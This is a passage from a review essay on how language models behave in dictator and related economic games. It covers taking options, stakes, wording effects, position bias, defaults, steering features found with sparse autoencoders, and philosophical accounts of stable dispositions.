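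Ma's regressions cannot distinguish these cases. The appendix to the December 2024 paper describes transfers only for the two versions of the game combined, and it doesn't give the share of transfers that were positive. It does show that the lowest transfer in the trials Ma kept was zero for six of the ten models, so those six never took money in these trials. Three of them (Llama 70B and both Qwen models) still transferred less on average when they could take, so they must have given less often or given smaller amounts.

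That is hard to reconcile with a fixed ranking, since these models never chose any of the added options. Their results may be stronger evidence against fixed rankings than List's data.

GPT-4o gave less on average when it could take money, but it was still more willing to give than people were. It occasionally took money, but never more than $20. At least three quarters of all its transfers were $13 or more, so even if all the smaller ones came from the take version, roughly half of its transfers in that version would still have been gifts. In the Danish experiment, 34% of people gave when they could also take.

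Some of this may be because the models pick the middle of whatever range of transfers they see. In Ma's give version, the middle is half of the extra money, which leaves both players with equal amounts, and in the take version it is zero. A model that picked the middle would therefore switch from an equal split to giving nothing when taking was allowed. Most of the models' transfers did cluster at zero and at half. Halliday's largest gifts count against this explanation in people, but Ma's design cannot rule it out in models.

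Another weakness of the regressions is that they adjust for the kinds of words each model used to explain its choice, such as words about friends or positive emotions. The taking option could change those words, in which case adjusting for them would distort its estimated effect. Because Ma assigned the two versions at random, simply comparing the average transfers would have been safer.

### Trials with the wrong sums

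Ma asked each model to state both players' final payments and dropped any trial in which the arithmetic was wrong. Llama 70B and GPT-4o got the sums right in about 96% of trials, Llama 405B in 90%, the larger Qwen model in 54%, the smaller Gemma model in 47% and the smaller Qwen model in 5%.

Dropping these trials could bias the results, because the difficulty of the arithmetic depends on the choice. A model that transfers nothing has very little to work out, but one that takes $37 has to subtract a negative number, and if it gets this wrong, its decision to take is excluded from the data.

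The trials lost from the smaller Gemma model were not a random sample. Ma assigned personality types at random, so half of the personas should have had a "Feeling" type, but only 38% did in the 4,582 remaining trials, a gap far too large to be chance. Feeling personas also gave more in this model, so giving was probably higher in the missing trials than in the remaining ones. The evidence is best for Llama 70B, Llama 405B and GPT-4o, which lost few trials and all transferred less when they could take.

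The ten models in the original experiment date from April to September 2024, so even the newest is more than two years old. DeepSeek-R1 70B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, also transferred less in the take version. This is some evidence that the effect isn't limited to models that answer immediately, but it comes from only one model.

### Predicting people is a different task

A model may be able to predict how people react to a taking option without reacting that way itself. In *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’ ability to predict*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025) gave models the instructions from human dictator games and asked what people would do. The 2024 draft, *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, covers 108 experiments from 12 countries. For each one, GPT-4 estimated how 1,000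 people in the experiment's country would choose.

In the 94 standard games, GPT-4 predicted that people would give 42.4% on average, but they gave 30.6%. Its biggest mistake was to predict that 21.6% of people would give everything away, when 8.5% did in the 41 experiments that reported this figure.

GPT-4 correctly predicted that fewer people would give in the eight experiments with a taking option. Its predicted share of givers, a measure that Ma's results do not include, fell from 77.4% to 55.5%. This fall of 22 percentage points is smaller than the 40 points in the Danish treatments without work, and much smaller than the 61 points between List's baseline and Take ($5). GPT-4 also predicted that people would give an average of 17.6% of the money in these eight games, but they took 16.7%.

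GPT-4 may have learned the direction of the effect from published accounts, but it had clearly not memorised the results, because its numbers were so far off. Its accuracy also did not differ significantly between studies published before and after 2021, which the draft gives as the end of GPT-4's training data. The eight sets of instructions differed from the other 94 in more than the taking option, so the comparison between them is loose.

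The published version reports the same "optimistic bias" in GPT-4o, which underestimated people's self-interest and overestimated their altruism. A researcher who used either model to forecast a new experiment would probably get the direction of the taking effect right but expect too much generosity.

A taking option can move a model's own transfers and its predictions of people's transfers in opposite directions. Ma ran another 10,000 trials per model in which the model predicted what a person with a given profile would do. The taking option lowered the predicted transfer in seven of ten models and raised it in two. One of the two was the larger Qwen model, which had itself transferred less when it could take. But the prompt first told the model to predict a person's behaviour and then asked how much the person "should" transfer, so some answers may be advice rather than predictions. Ma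 again dropped about half of the larger Qwen model's trials for wrong sums.

### Five stakes and ten models

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They adapted a 2011 experiment by Steffen Andersen and colleagues, in which villagers in northeast India played ultimatum games for sums of up to 20,000 rupees, or about 1,600 hours' wages. The models divided sums ranging from 20 to 200,000 rupees. In half of the prompts, the researchers told the model that it already had 493 rupees, and in the other half that it had none. They ran each combination of game, sum and wealth 150 times.

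The table shows the average share that each model gave in the dictator game, with both levels of wealth combined.

| Model | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6% | 21% | 20% | 13% | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 48% | 50% | 48% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 46% | 43% | 47% | 47% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46% | 39% | 13% | 27% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6% | 14% | 12% | 1% | 2% |
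| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 23% | 25% | 13% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 25% | 47% | 31% | 45% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5% | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 50% | 20% | 35% | 50% |

Two of the model names may be wrong. The paper's text refers to GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, but its list of model identifiers has GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

People give a slightly smaller share as the stakes rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to this pattern, although its share did not fall at every step. GPT-5.1 gave nearly half of the smallest and largest sums but only 13% of 2,000 rupees. Sonnet 4.5 had a similar dip. No theory of fairness predicts that a person should give a large share of 200 rupees, a small share of 2,000 and a large share again of 200,000. Chance cannot explain Sonnet's dip either, since the model gave exactly 20% of the 2,000 rupees in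 all 300 runs.

The levels of giving are also hard to interpret, because the prompt included the advice that a proposer "should offer the minimum possible amount" to leave with as much money as possible. Andersen and colleagues had used similar language to encourage low offers so that they could see how people responded to them. DeepSeek-R1's zeros may therefore reflect this advice as much as selfishness. One of its published chains of reasoning, from the ultimatum game, describes the experiment as "nudging me towards offering 1". GPT-4 gave away about half despite similar advice.

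Half of the models gave more in the dictator game than they offered in the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues take this as a failure of strategic reasoning. They may be right, but the ultimatum prompt also contained a longer argument for a minimal offer, so the recipient's power to refuse was not the only difference between the two prompts.

### Why stated wealth is not earned money

Nine of the ten models offered less in the ultimatum game when they already had 493 rupees. Offers fell by about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5, 9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and between 1 and 4 for the other five. Gemini 1.5 Pro offered 1 point more. The Indian villagers also offered about 1 point more if they had earned money beforehand, but this difference was not significant, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points.

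This differs from the finding that people give less of the money they have earned, because those people divided their earnings, while the 493 rupees were not part of the sum being divided. A dictator who has savings elsewhere has no stronger claim to a new windfall. If anything, someone who dislikes inequality should give more when she is already richer than the recipient.

The villagers had earned their wealth, 493 rupees on average, in a task before the game. The models only read a sentence stating that they had 493 rupees "in wealth", with no mention of work. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 distinguished this wealth from the money at stake, writing that the existing 493 "isn't part of the experiment's split".

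In the ultimatum game, a richer proposer might also offer less because they can better afford a refusal. The dictator game removes this motive because the recipient can't refuse, but Polachek and colleagues report the effect of wealth only for ultimatum offers.

Their figures for Sonnet 4.5 nonetheless suggest that wealth had a large effect in the dictator game at one stake. With 20,000 rupees to divide, the model gave 35% on average, and the published standard error matches 150 runs at 50% and 150 at 20%. There were 150 runs at each level of wealth, so the sentence about wealth most likely switched the model from one answer to the other. We can't tell from the averages which level of wealth went with which answer. The same sentence made no difference at 20, 200, 2,000 or 200,000 rupees.

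No published experiment appears to have compared earned money with a windfall in otherwise identical dictator games played by language models. Of the four Danish treatments, Ma used only the two that involved no work. Einwiller and colleagues changed the amount and the unit but not where the money came from.

### How to run List's experiment on a model

The missing test would be easy to run. It could use List's four treatments almost unchanged, with each decision in a fresh conversation and transfers in steps of fifty cents.

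| Treatment | Money before the decision | Allowed transfers | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $10 for the dictator and $5 for the recipient, both windfalls | $0 to $5 | $2.50 |
| Take ($1) | Same as baseline | −$1 to $5 | $2 |
| Take ($5) | Same as baseline | −$5 to $5 | $0 |
| Earnings | The same amounts, earned by both players | −$5 to $5 | $0 |

Take ($1) is particularly useful for testing models because it separates a model that picks the middle of the range, which would still give $2, from one that reacts as many of List's dictators did, which would give nothing. A further version could let the dictator give up to $6, with no option to take. If the share of gifts changed as much in that version as in Take ($1), the model would be reacting to any change in the list of options, not to taking in particular.

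The main outcome should be the share of transfers above zero. Researchers should also report the shares at zero and below zero, to check whether the model takes money often enough for a fixed ranking of the possible transfers to explain the fall in gifts.

#### Wordings instead of repetitions

Running the same prompt repeatedly sometimes adds no information. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes a game in which players could share 30 cents with one of two fictional people, labelled Bayesian and Egalitarian. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the Bayesian nothing and the Egalitarian 15 cents in every run. People's median gifts were also 0 and 15 cents, but their individual gifts varied.

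The replication therefore needs many wordings, and every treatment should use the same ones. Tak and colleagues' dictator game is a good starting point because it specifies the allowed amounts, varies the sum from $5 to $15, and has several equivalent wordings for each sum. Researchers could write 40 wordings for List's treatments, run each ten times per treatment, and calculate how much the share of gifts falls for each wording.

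If this fall has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points across wordings, the margin of error on the average fall would be about 13 points with 40 wordings, compared with about 29 points with ten. The 36-point fall that List found in Take ($1) would then be easy to detect with 40 wordings. Running the four treatments would take 1,600 conversations per model, less than a sixth of the number Ma used.

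The prompts should contain no persona, no advice about how to make the most money and no instruction to act like a human. The researchers' software should calculate the payoffs, so that no choice is dropped from the data because of a model's arithmetic errors. Researchers should check that the model understands the rules in a separate conversation, so that the questions can't influence its decision. They should also record each model's exact identifier, given the confusion over model names in Polachek and colleagues' paper.

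#### Giving a model something to earn

List's players sorted mail for half an hour to earn their money. A model could sort a list of addresses by postcode and then be told that it had earned $10 for the work and that the recipient had earned $5 for the same task. Comparing this treatment with Take ($5) would show whether earning the money makes the model less likely to take, as it did in people.

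However, the model in the Earnings treatment has also just done a long task, so that comparison changes two things at once. One control could have the model sort the same addresses and then receive its $10 by chance. Another could skip the sorting and state that both players had earned their money. If the statement alone had as much effect as the work, the model would be responding to the description of the money as earned.

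Real payment is harder to arrange because there is no obvious way to pay the model, though researchers could pick one run at random and pay a real recipient whatever the model left them. They could at least run the same 40 wordings on people, some paid and some not. The unpaid group would be a fairer comparison for the models than Maryland students who played for cash in 2005.

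## What moves a language model's choice?

Several things could cause a language model to give away $50 of $100. The model may recognise the dictator game from its training text, or act out a role that the prompt assigned. The wording may suggest a norm, such as sharing equally. Developers may have trained the model to give answers that people approve of. If the prompt lists the possible amounts, the model may favour $50 because of its place in the list, or because the prompt has already filled it in.

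Researchers cannot tell these causes apart from the split alone. They have to change one cause while holding the others fixed, and few dictator-game studies of models do this, so some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments on voting, investment and shared resources.

### Recognising a famous experiment

Cook and colleagues' currency story hid the dictator game but also brought in the customs of trading. A more neutral disguise would be a better test. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which the model chooses between yellow and blue, with no hint of game theory in the prompt. The idea is that a model that doesn't recognise the game will play less like a game theorist, as people do when nobody has told them what game they are playing.

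Another approach is to keep the game recognisable but change the payoffs so that the famous result no longer earns the most points. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game. In the altered version, a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 of the 100 points instead of nothing. To earn the most points, she should reject any offer below 40 and accept any offer above it. The models responded twenty times to each of nine fixed offers between 10 and 50 points.

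Of the twelve models, only the one trained to reason switched from rejecting to accepting offers at the point the new payoffs required. Two others moved their switching point part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three never had one. Only one of the remaining models behaved as if it were recalling published results. It had no switching point until the payoffs changed, and then switched at the offer typical of people in the ordinary game. The other failures look more like trouble using the payoffs than like recall.

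People can also recognise an experiment. Dictators in a laboratory know that someone is studying them, while the people at the Las Vegas bus stop did not know and shared nothing. But few participants will have read the published averages, which a model's training text may well include.

### One word in the system prompt

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, first released in April 2026 and revised in October, provides the cleanest test of an assigned role. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. They changed only whether the system prompt called the model a "decision maker", a "generous decision maker" or a "selfish decision maker".

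The model gave an average of 46.4% of the money when the prompt had no adjective, 49.1% when told to be a generous decision maker and 22.1% when told to be a selfish one. Giving therefore rose by less than 3 percentage points with "generous" and fell by 24 with "selfish".

The nearest human comparison is an experiment by de Quidt and colleagues, in which telling people the expected result had an effect of roughly 40 cents out of $10. Giving the model the word "selfish" reduced the recipient's share by about $2.40 on the same scale. But de Quidt and colleagues only hinted at a hypothesis, while "selfish" amounts to an instruction. People asked to act selfishly might keep even more.

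### Finding the features behind the word

The researchers then looked for which parts of the model's internal activity distinguished "generous" from "selfish". They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable idea.

For each layer of the model, they subtracted the activations under the selfish prompt from those under the generous one. If δ is this difference and d is the direction of a feature, the feature's score is

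A = δ · d

The score is large, positive or negative, when changing the word moves the model a long way along that feature's direction.

To exclude features that respond only to one particular sentence, the researchers repeated the calculation with eight more pairs of prompts. These changed the sum of money, replaced the adjectives with words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic", or reworded the task. The researchers kept a feature only if it was among the 1,000 highest-scoring in its layer for every pair and always pointed in the same direction. From these they took the top 2,048, about one in every 4,000 features in the model, most of them in the middle layers.

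To see what the features meant, the researchers checked which words each one made more likely. About two thirds of the features linked to strategy made words such as "zero" and "minimal" more likely, and one third did the same for words such as "split" and "equal". The researchers also compared how active the features were on two sets of unrelated questions, one requiring several steps of reasoning, as in arithmetic problems, and the other requiring quicker judgments, such as whether a sentence was positive or negative.

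### Changing the features

To test whether these features affect giving, the researchers kept the generous prompt but replaced some of the features' activations with their values under the selfish prompt. Replacing the values of the 328 features most associated with multi-step reasoning lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. Replacing those of the 327 features most associated with quick judgments lowered it by 1.0 point, and replacing those of a random selection of the remaining features lowered it by 0.6 points. Putting values from the generous prompt into the selfish prompt raised giving in a similar pattern.

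They then combined the differences for both groups of features into a single vector f and added it to the model's activations h under the neutral prompt:

h′ = h + αf

The model moved towards an equal split when α was positive and towards giving nothing when it was negative. The effect grew steadily with the size of α, so the features can change the split without the prompt assigning a role.

The same vector also changed the model's choices in other games. In a trust game, an investor decides how much of $100 to send to a partner, who receives three times that amount and may return some. The model invested 16.4% without the vector, 43.2% when the researchers added it and 2.8% when they subtracted it. Adding the vector also raised contributions to a public good, and subtracting it lowered them.

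It is less clear that the vector represents altruism. In the ultimatum game, adding it raised the minimum offer the model would accept as responder. A generous responder would accept less, so this result fits a preference for equal shares better than concern for the other player.

The vector might represent amounts to give rather than a preference. Some of the example features the researchers list promote the words "zero" and "0", or "split" and "50", which are close to answers to the dictator game. Arithmetic problems are full of numbers, which might explain why the features active on them had the largest effect. A vector that meant "nothing" at one end and "about half" at the other would produce much of the pattern across the games.

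The researchers checked whether the vector changes numerical answers in general, and found that it barely affected the model's answers to three short arithmetic puzzles. But a puzzle has one correct answer, which may be harder to shift than a choice about how much to send. A stricter check would be to ask the model to divide $100 between two of its own accounts, so that nobody else gains or loses.

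The researchers note that the pattern resembles theories in which people use self-control to override selfish impulses, but do not claim that the model has such a process. Their interventions show that these features can change giving. Finding out whether the features also produce the model's usual 46% would require switching them off under the neutral prompt.

### Turning a personality up and down

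A single adjective gives only two settings. Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, varied the strength of a personality trait continuously. They wrote one prompt for a person high in a trait and another for a person low in it, and ran the model on both. Each possible next word then received the score

P(high) + λ × (P(high) − P(low))

where P(high) and P(low) are the word's probabilities under the two prompts. Raising λ favours words that are more likely under the high-trait prompt. The researchers converted the scores back into probabilities and drew the next word from them.

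The model divided $100 with a coworker at seven values of λ, from −30 to 30. The correlation between λ and the amount given was 0.74 for honesty-humility (a trait that covers sincerity, fairness and lack of greed), 0.49 for agreeableness and −0.03 for emotionality. Studies of people find the same order, with honesty-humility the best predictor of giving and emotionality not a predictor.

Only the order of the correlations can be compared between people and the model, not their size. The human correlations describe differences between people, while Yeh and colleagues chose the range of settings for the model, and a wider range would normally give a higher correlation. The range they chose was very wide. The formula uses only the high-trait prompt at λ = 0 and only the low-trait prompt at λ = −1, so every other setting they tried exaggerates the contrast between the two prompts instead of representing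 a milder personality.

The high honesty-humility prompt described the model as never taking advantage of others and having no interest in a lavish lifestyle, which is close to an instruction to share. The emotionality result is more informative because emotionality has little to do with sharing. Changing the strength of that description left the gifts almost unchanged, so the model was responding to what the descriptions meant, not just to having a persona.

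### A norm in the wording

In the voting experiment in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, released in March 2026, the only role given to the models was that of a living person. The experiment described the vote in two ways, with the same outcomes except in an exact tie. In the first description, anyone who chooses option A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half of all people choose B. In the second, those who chose B die if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B.

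The share of trials in which models chose B rose from 4.3% to 68.8% overall, but the change varied by model family. The Claude models never chose B with the first description and never chose A with the second, though they declined to choose in at least a quarter of trials with each description. The Mistral models went from 0% to 100% choosing B, while the DeepSeek models went only from 25% to 35%.

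A norm could explain the reversal, because the first description makes B look like a pointless risk while the second makes it look like the way to save everyone. But the second description also leaves readers to work out that A is always safe, which the first states outright. Adding that sentence to the second description would test the norm explanation. If most models still chose B, the emphasis on saving everyone would be the more likely cause.

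The researchers did not test the two descriptions on people. The closest human evidence from a dictator game is Capraro and Vanzo's test of six verbs, in which "steal" drew 25 percentage points more generosity than "boost". *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) attributes human giving to the psychological discomfort of departing from an equal split, which depends on how far a person departs and how strongly she tends to follow rules. This explanation is close to Krupka and Weber's model. If it also held for language models, a wording that only slightly changed what people consider appropriate should not completely reverse a model's choice.

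### Training for approval

Many models give more than people do. This may be because developers train chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly, and few raters would object to an even split. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), models are fairer than people in dictator and ultimatum games across model generations and prompting strategies, so the difference probably doesn't come from any single prompt.

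That does not show that approval is the cause, because models may have learned from ordinary text that people usually share equally. GPT-4, for example, overestimated how much people give. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* also reports that models play closer to the game-theoretic solution than people do in "beauty contests", where players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. Approval does not obviously explain that difference.

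Training can certainly create a preference. In July 2026, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a particular attitude to financial risk. They described the value of an investment as

V = μ − βR

where μ is its expected return, R measures its risk (strictly, the average of the squared return) and β is the dislike of risk. The model began with a β of about 0.0091. After training towards 0.0045, its choices between investments it had not seen during training implied a β of 0.0046. A second copy, trained towards 0.0001, ended at 0.00009.

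Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test of whether training a model for people's approval changes how much it gives. The test would compare the model's splits before and after training on people's ratings, using a prompt that both versions can answer. An unfinished sentence would probably work better than a question, because a model without that training tends to continue text instead of following instructions.

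The human counterpart to a model's training is the wish to look good. Hoffman and colleagues tried to remove that wish by hiding each dictator's choice. Hiding a model's answer would not undo its training, so a private setting cannot show what the model would have done without that training.

### First in the list

Buchanan and Foster also measured how often an option's position determines a model's choice. Seven open-weight models chose between two investments, A and B, then chose again after the researchers swapped them. A model that picks the same letter both times, and so switches investments, is responding to the option's position or label rather than its content.

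| Choice | Share of pairs decided by position |
|---|---|
| One investment has a higher return and less risk | 0% (0 of 1,260) |
| One has a higher return but more risk | 14% |
| Both are about equally attractive to the model | 42% |

The same bias can change a model's choice when two options are close and leave it unchanged when they are far apart. Suppose being listed first adds 1 point to an option's internal score. If one investment is better by 2 points, it leads by 3 when listed first and by 1 when listed second, so the model chooses it either way. If it is better by half a point, it leads by 1.5 when listed first but trails by 0.5 when listed second, so the model chooses it only when it is listed first.

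When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the estimated position bias grew in three and reversed direction in the fourth.

The order of options can also make a group of models look better at reaching agreement than it is. Bin Tareaf had 24 copies of a model meet in pairs and try to settle on one name from a list of ten. When every copy saw the list in the same order, they seemed to agree without much negotiation. When each copy saw its own shuffled list, agreement took one and a half to two and a half times as long in seven of the eight models tested, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably.

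The closest human comparison is Halliday's evidence that dictators do not simply pick a point partway up the range of transfers. An open dictator game has no list of options, but when a model must choose between "give" and "keep", their order could affect its answer if it is nearly indifferent. Swapping the order and averaging the answers is a simple precaution.

### A number already filled in

A default is an option that takes effect unless someone changes it. In October 2026, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested seven models in a game where four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. Taking about 11 each is best for the group, and a selfish player should take about 18 if the others do the same. The researchers sometimes set the default to 26, which suits neither goal, and introduced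 it in four ways. The table gives the probability that each of the six models with complete figures chose 26.

| Model | "You can change it" | "Keep it or choose another" | "Whatever number you prefer" | "The system suggests" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 88% | 50% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 33% | 86% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62% | 99% | 49% | 100% |
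| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results of Montero-Porras and colleagues support the claim that a test with one wording can badly misjudge a model, but not their conclusion that the wording matters more than the model. Across all the numbers they filled in, the average pull of the default ranged from 42 to 70 percentage points depending on the wording. Within any one wording, the pull varied across models and numbers with a standard deviation of about 40 points. Their conclusion fits the four models in the middle of the table, but GPT-5.1 nearly always followed the default and Llama almost never did.

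The effect of the wording also depended on the game. In a second game, where players contributed to a shared fund, "whatever number you prefer" again had the least influence, but "the system suggests" no longer had more influence than the neutral wording.

People follow defaults too, partly because accepting one saves effort and partly because they read it as a recommendation. A model saves no comparable effort by writing 26 instead of 18, so the second reason more plausibly applies to both people and models. In an earlier experiment where people played a similar game, the effect faded over repeated rounds once the default was gone. Montero-Porras and colleagues gave each model a single decision, so they could not test whether the effect fades in models.

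### An option that nobody wants

Adding an option can change a model's choice even when the new option is worse than the others. Buchanan and Foster added a third investment with a lower return and more risk than either of the first two. This changed the odds of choosing one of the original investments over the other in every model, though it should not have. They scored stability from 0 to 1, where 1 means the odds did not change. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.92, meaning the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2. Gemma 4 averaged 0.12, a factor of about 15. The models' rankings were steadier than these odds, so the change showed mainly in close choices.

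In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) found the same problem in Jev, a commercial model that sorts text into categories. Adding even an unrelated category that received at most 0.1% of the probability typically changed the odds between the two leading answers by more than 20%. When the researchers asked a separate yes-or-no question about each category, the effect nearly vanished, but the model picked the right category 8.7 percentage points less often.

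People's choices also depend on what else is available. When a new option is added, they tend to switch to it from similar options. They also tend to favour an option that is clearly better than a decoy, and to prefer a compromise between extremes. Jev showed the first tendency but not the second, and the experiment did not test the third.

These results suggest a more mundane explanation for Ma's finding that some models gave less when they could take, even though they never took. Adding any option might have changed the models' odds of giving rather than doing nothing.

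### Which causes are reasons?

A change in the prompt is a relevant reason if it would still matter to someone who understood the whole situation. Position is not a relevant reason, because moving an investment from option A to option B changes nothing about the investment. A position effect may be perfectly predictable, but it doesn't show what the model prefers. A default is not a relevant reason either, unless whoever chose it knows something useful about the decision.

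A change in wording justifies a different choice when it adds information. For example, learning that the recipient owns the money is a reason to leave her more of it. The two voting descriptions imply the same consequences, so a model that reverses its answer between them is either reacting to emphasis or failing to work out those consequences.

A model assigned a selfish role has good reason to keep more, but its choice is then evidence about how well it follows instructions. A model may also reasonably treat the question as an exercise if it recognises an experiment in which no money will change hands. If the payoffs have changed and the model still repeats a famous result, it has made a mistake.

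Training for approval is part of how a model comes to treat some things as reasons, much as upbringing is for a person, so it does not belong in either category. An even split does not become arbitrary because training produced it, just as a person's fairness does not become arbitrary because her parents taught it.

An extra option may or may not give someone a reason to change their choice. A third investment that is worse than the other two in every respect gives no reason to choose differently between them. The option to take a recipient's money can give a reason, because it offers the dictator a larger payoff and may change what giving nothing means.

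## Can behaviour this variable express a stable disposition?

A disposition is a lasting tendency to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. Salt dissolves in water but not in oil, and it stops dissolving once the water holds about 36 grams per 100 millilitres. Salt's properties are stable even though its behaviour varies with the conditions, and a chemist knows in advance which conditions matter.

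A dictator who gives $3 in the ordinary game and nothing when she can also take may have as stable a disposition as someone who gives the same amount in both. Her choices show only that she doesn't give $3 in all circumstances. Unvarying behaviour doesn't prove that someone cares about fairness, either. GPT-4o always gave $50 in Wang and colleagues' dictator games, which could reflect a preference for equal shares or just a tendency to write "50" when asked to divide 100. Telling the model that the recipient had earned the money would help to separate these explanations, since only a preference for equal shares would give it a reason to change its answer.

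On the simplest philosophical account, something has a disposition if it would respond in a certain way under certain conditions. The philosopher C. B. Martin showed in 1994 that this isn't quite right by imagining a dead wire attached to a device that makes it live the instant anything touches it. Current would flow if someone touched the wire, but the wire is dead until then. Something can also have a disposition without responding in the expected way. A glass packed in foam is fragile even though it would survive a fall.

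Dictator games may have both problems. If people give only because the experiment makes them feel they ought to, the test creates the generosity it was supposed to detect, much as Martin's device does. And a generous person at the Las Vegas bus stop might have kept all her casino chips because approaching a stranger was embarrassing. Her embarrassment would then have worked like the foam. Anyone can explain away a selfish act by saying that something hid the person's generosity, so we can test a claim about a disposition only if we specify beforehand which conditions bring the behaviour out and which suppress it.

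### General generosity and particular situations

It helps to divide a person's gift into parts:

gift = m + a + b + c + e

Here m is the average gift over all people and situations, and a is how much more than others this person gives in general. The situation raises or lowers everyone's gift by b. How far this person departs from what a and b predict in this situation is c, and e covers passing influences such as mood.

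List's experiment measured differences in b. A person's stable disposition would show up in a or c. An experimenter can tell c from e only by testing the same person in the same situation more than once.

Frei and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between gifts two years apart, which reflects both general generosity (a) and responses specific to the situation (c). Wang and Navarro-Martinez found a correlation of 0.21 between the ordinary game and donations in the square, which reflects only a if the two situations have nothing else in common. If both figures are typical, general generosity accounts for about 21% of the variation between people in one situation, responses specific to that situation for about 24%, and passing influences for about 55%. These percentages are only a rough guide because the two correlations come from different people and different kinds of giving.

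### Do people have general character traits?

Some philosophers, known as situationists, think a is close to zero. Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that people may have no ordinary character traits, such as honesty or kindness. John Doris took a more moderate position in his 2002 book *Lack of Character*. He accepted narrow traits, such as honesty in exams, but doubted that people have broad ones that show in many different situations.

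One of their best-known examples is a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, in which 40 theology students walked past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) lists stranger influences, including the smell of cinnamon rolls, which seemed to make people more helpful, and lawnmower noise, which seemed to make them less helpful.

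But these experiments compared different groups, so they measured how the situation changed average behaviour. Being in a hurry could make every student less likely to stop and help, even if the kindest students were still the most likely to do so. Situationists need evidence that people who behave well in one situation are no more likely than others to behave well in the next.

The classic evidence of that kind comes from Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, who gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in the 1920s. The average correlation between different tests of honesty was only about 0.23. That is low for predicting a single act, but averaging many acts removes much of the chance variation. If single tests correlate at r, the averages of two sets of k tests correlate at

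kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.23 and nine tests in each set, this comes to 0.73. A trait can therefore influence each act only weakly and still largely determine who is more honest overall.

Doris could reply that someone deciding whether to trust a stranger with a wallet needs to predict one act. The dictator-game results support him on that point. The average correlation between games and behaviour in the field is about 0.14, so a single gift is a weak predictor of how someone will behave in a very different situation. But even this weak correlation is enough to refute the view that people have no general tendencies at all.

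### If–then profiles

Critics of situationism can also define traits to account for the effects of situations. In 1995 the psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that personality consists largely of stable if–then patterns, such as becoming aggressive when teased but not when scolded. They were interested in c in the equation.

In this invented example, Nora and Omar give the same amount on average but have different profiles.

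| Situation | Average dictator | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall | $3 | $5 | $2 |
| Recipient earned the money | $5 | $4 | $6 |
| Dictator earned the money | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Average | $3 | $3 | $3 |

Nora is unusually generous with windfalls and Omar is unusually willing to reward work, but an experimenter who looked only at their averages would conclude that they are equally generous.

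However, three if–then rules can fit any three gifts. If Nora had given $0, $4 and $5 instead, the experimenter could have written a different profile that fitted just as well. A profile written after the fact therefore only lists what someone did. It starts to count as evidence of a disposition if Nora repeats the pattern when she plays all three games again. It explains more if it follows from a principle that covers new cases. For example, if Omar rewards work, he should give more than half when both players worked and the recipient did most of the work.

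To check for repetition, Mischel, Shoda and Jack Wright had observers record how children at a summer camp behaved in five kinds of situation, such as being teased by another child or praised by an adult. They compared each child with the others in the same situation, then checked whether the child's profile across the five situations was similar in two separate sets of observations. The average correlation was about 0.5 for verbal aggression and considerably lower for some other behaviours, so the profiles showed some stability but were far from fixed.

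*Beyond Static Personas* (2026) looked for an equivalent inside language models. The researchers asked 1,200 questions on each of four topics and recorded the activity of neurons linked to personas. Questions on the same topic produced similar activity. However, their statistical method is designed to find whatever best separates the groups it is given, and questions on one topic share much of their vocabulary. This similarity may therefore reflect what the questions are about. To find a profile like Omar's, researchers would have to show that a model's choices follow the same pattern in new versions of each situation.

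### Following a norm if others do

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow if they believe that enough other people follow it and that enough other people think they should. People can keep this preference but behave differently when the situation changes those beliefs. If a taking option leads a dictator to expect that most people in her position would give nothing, she may give nothing too.

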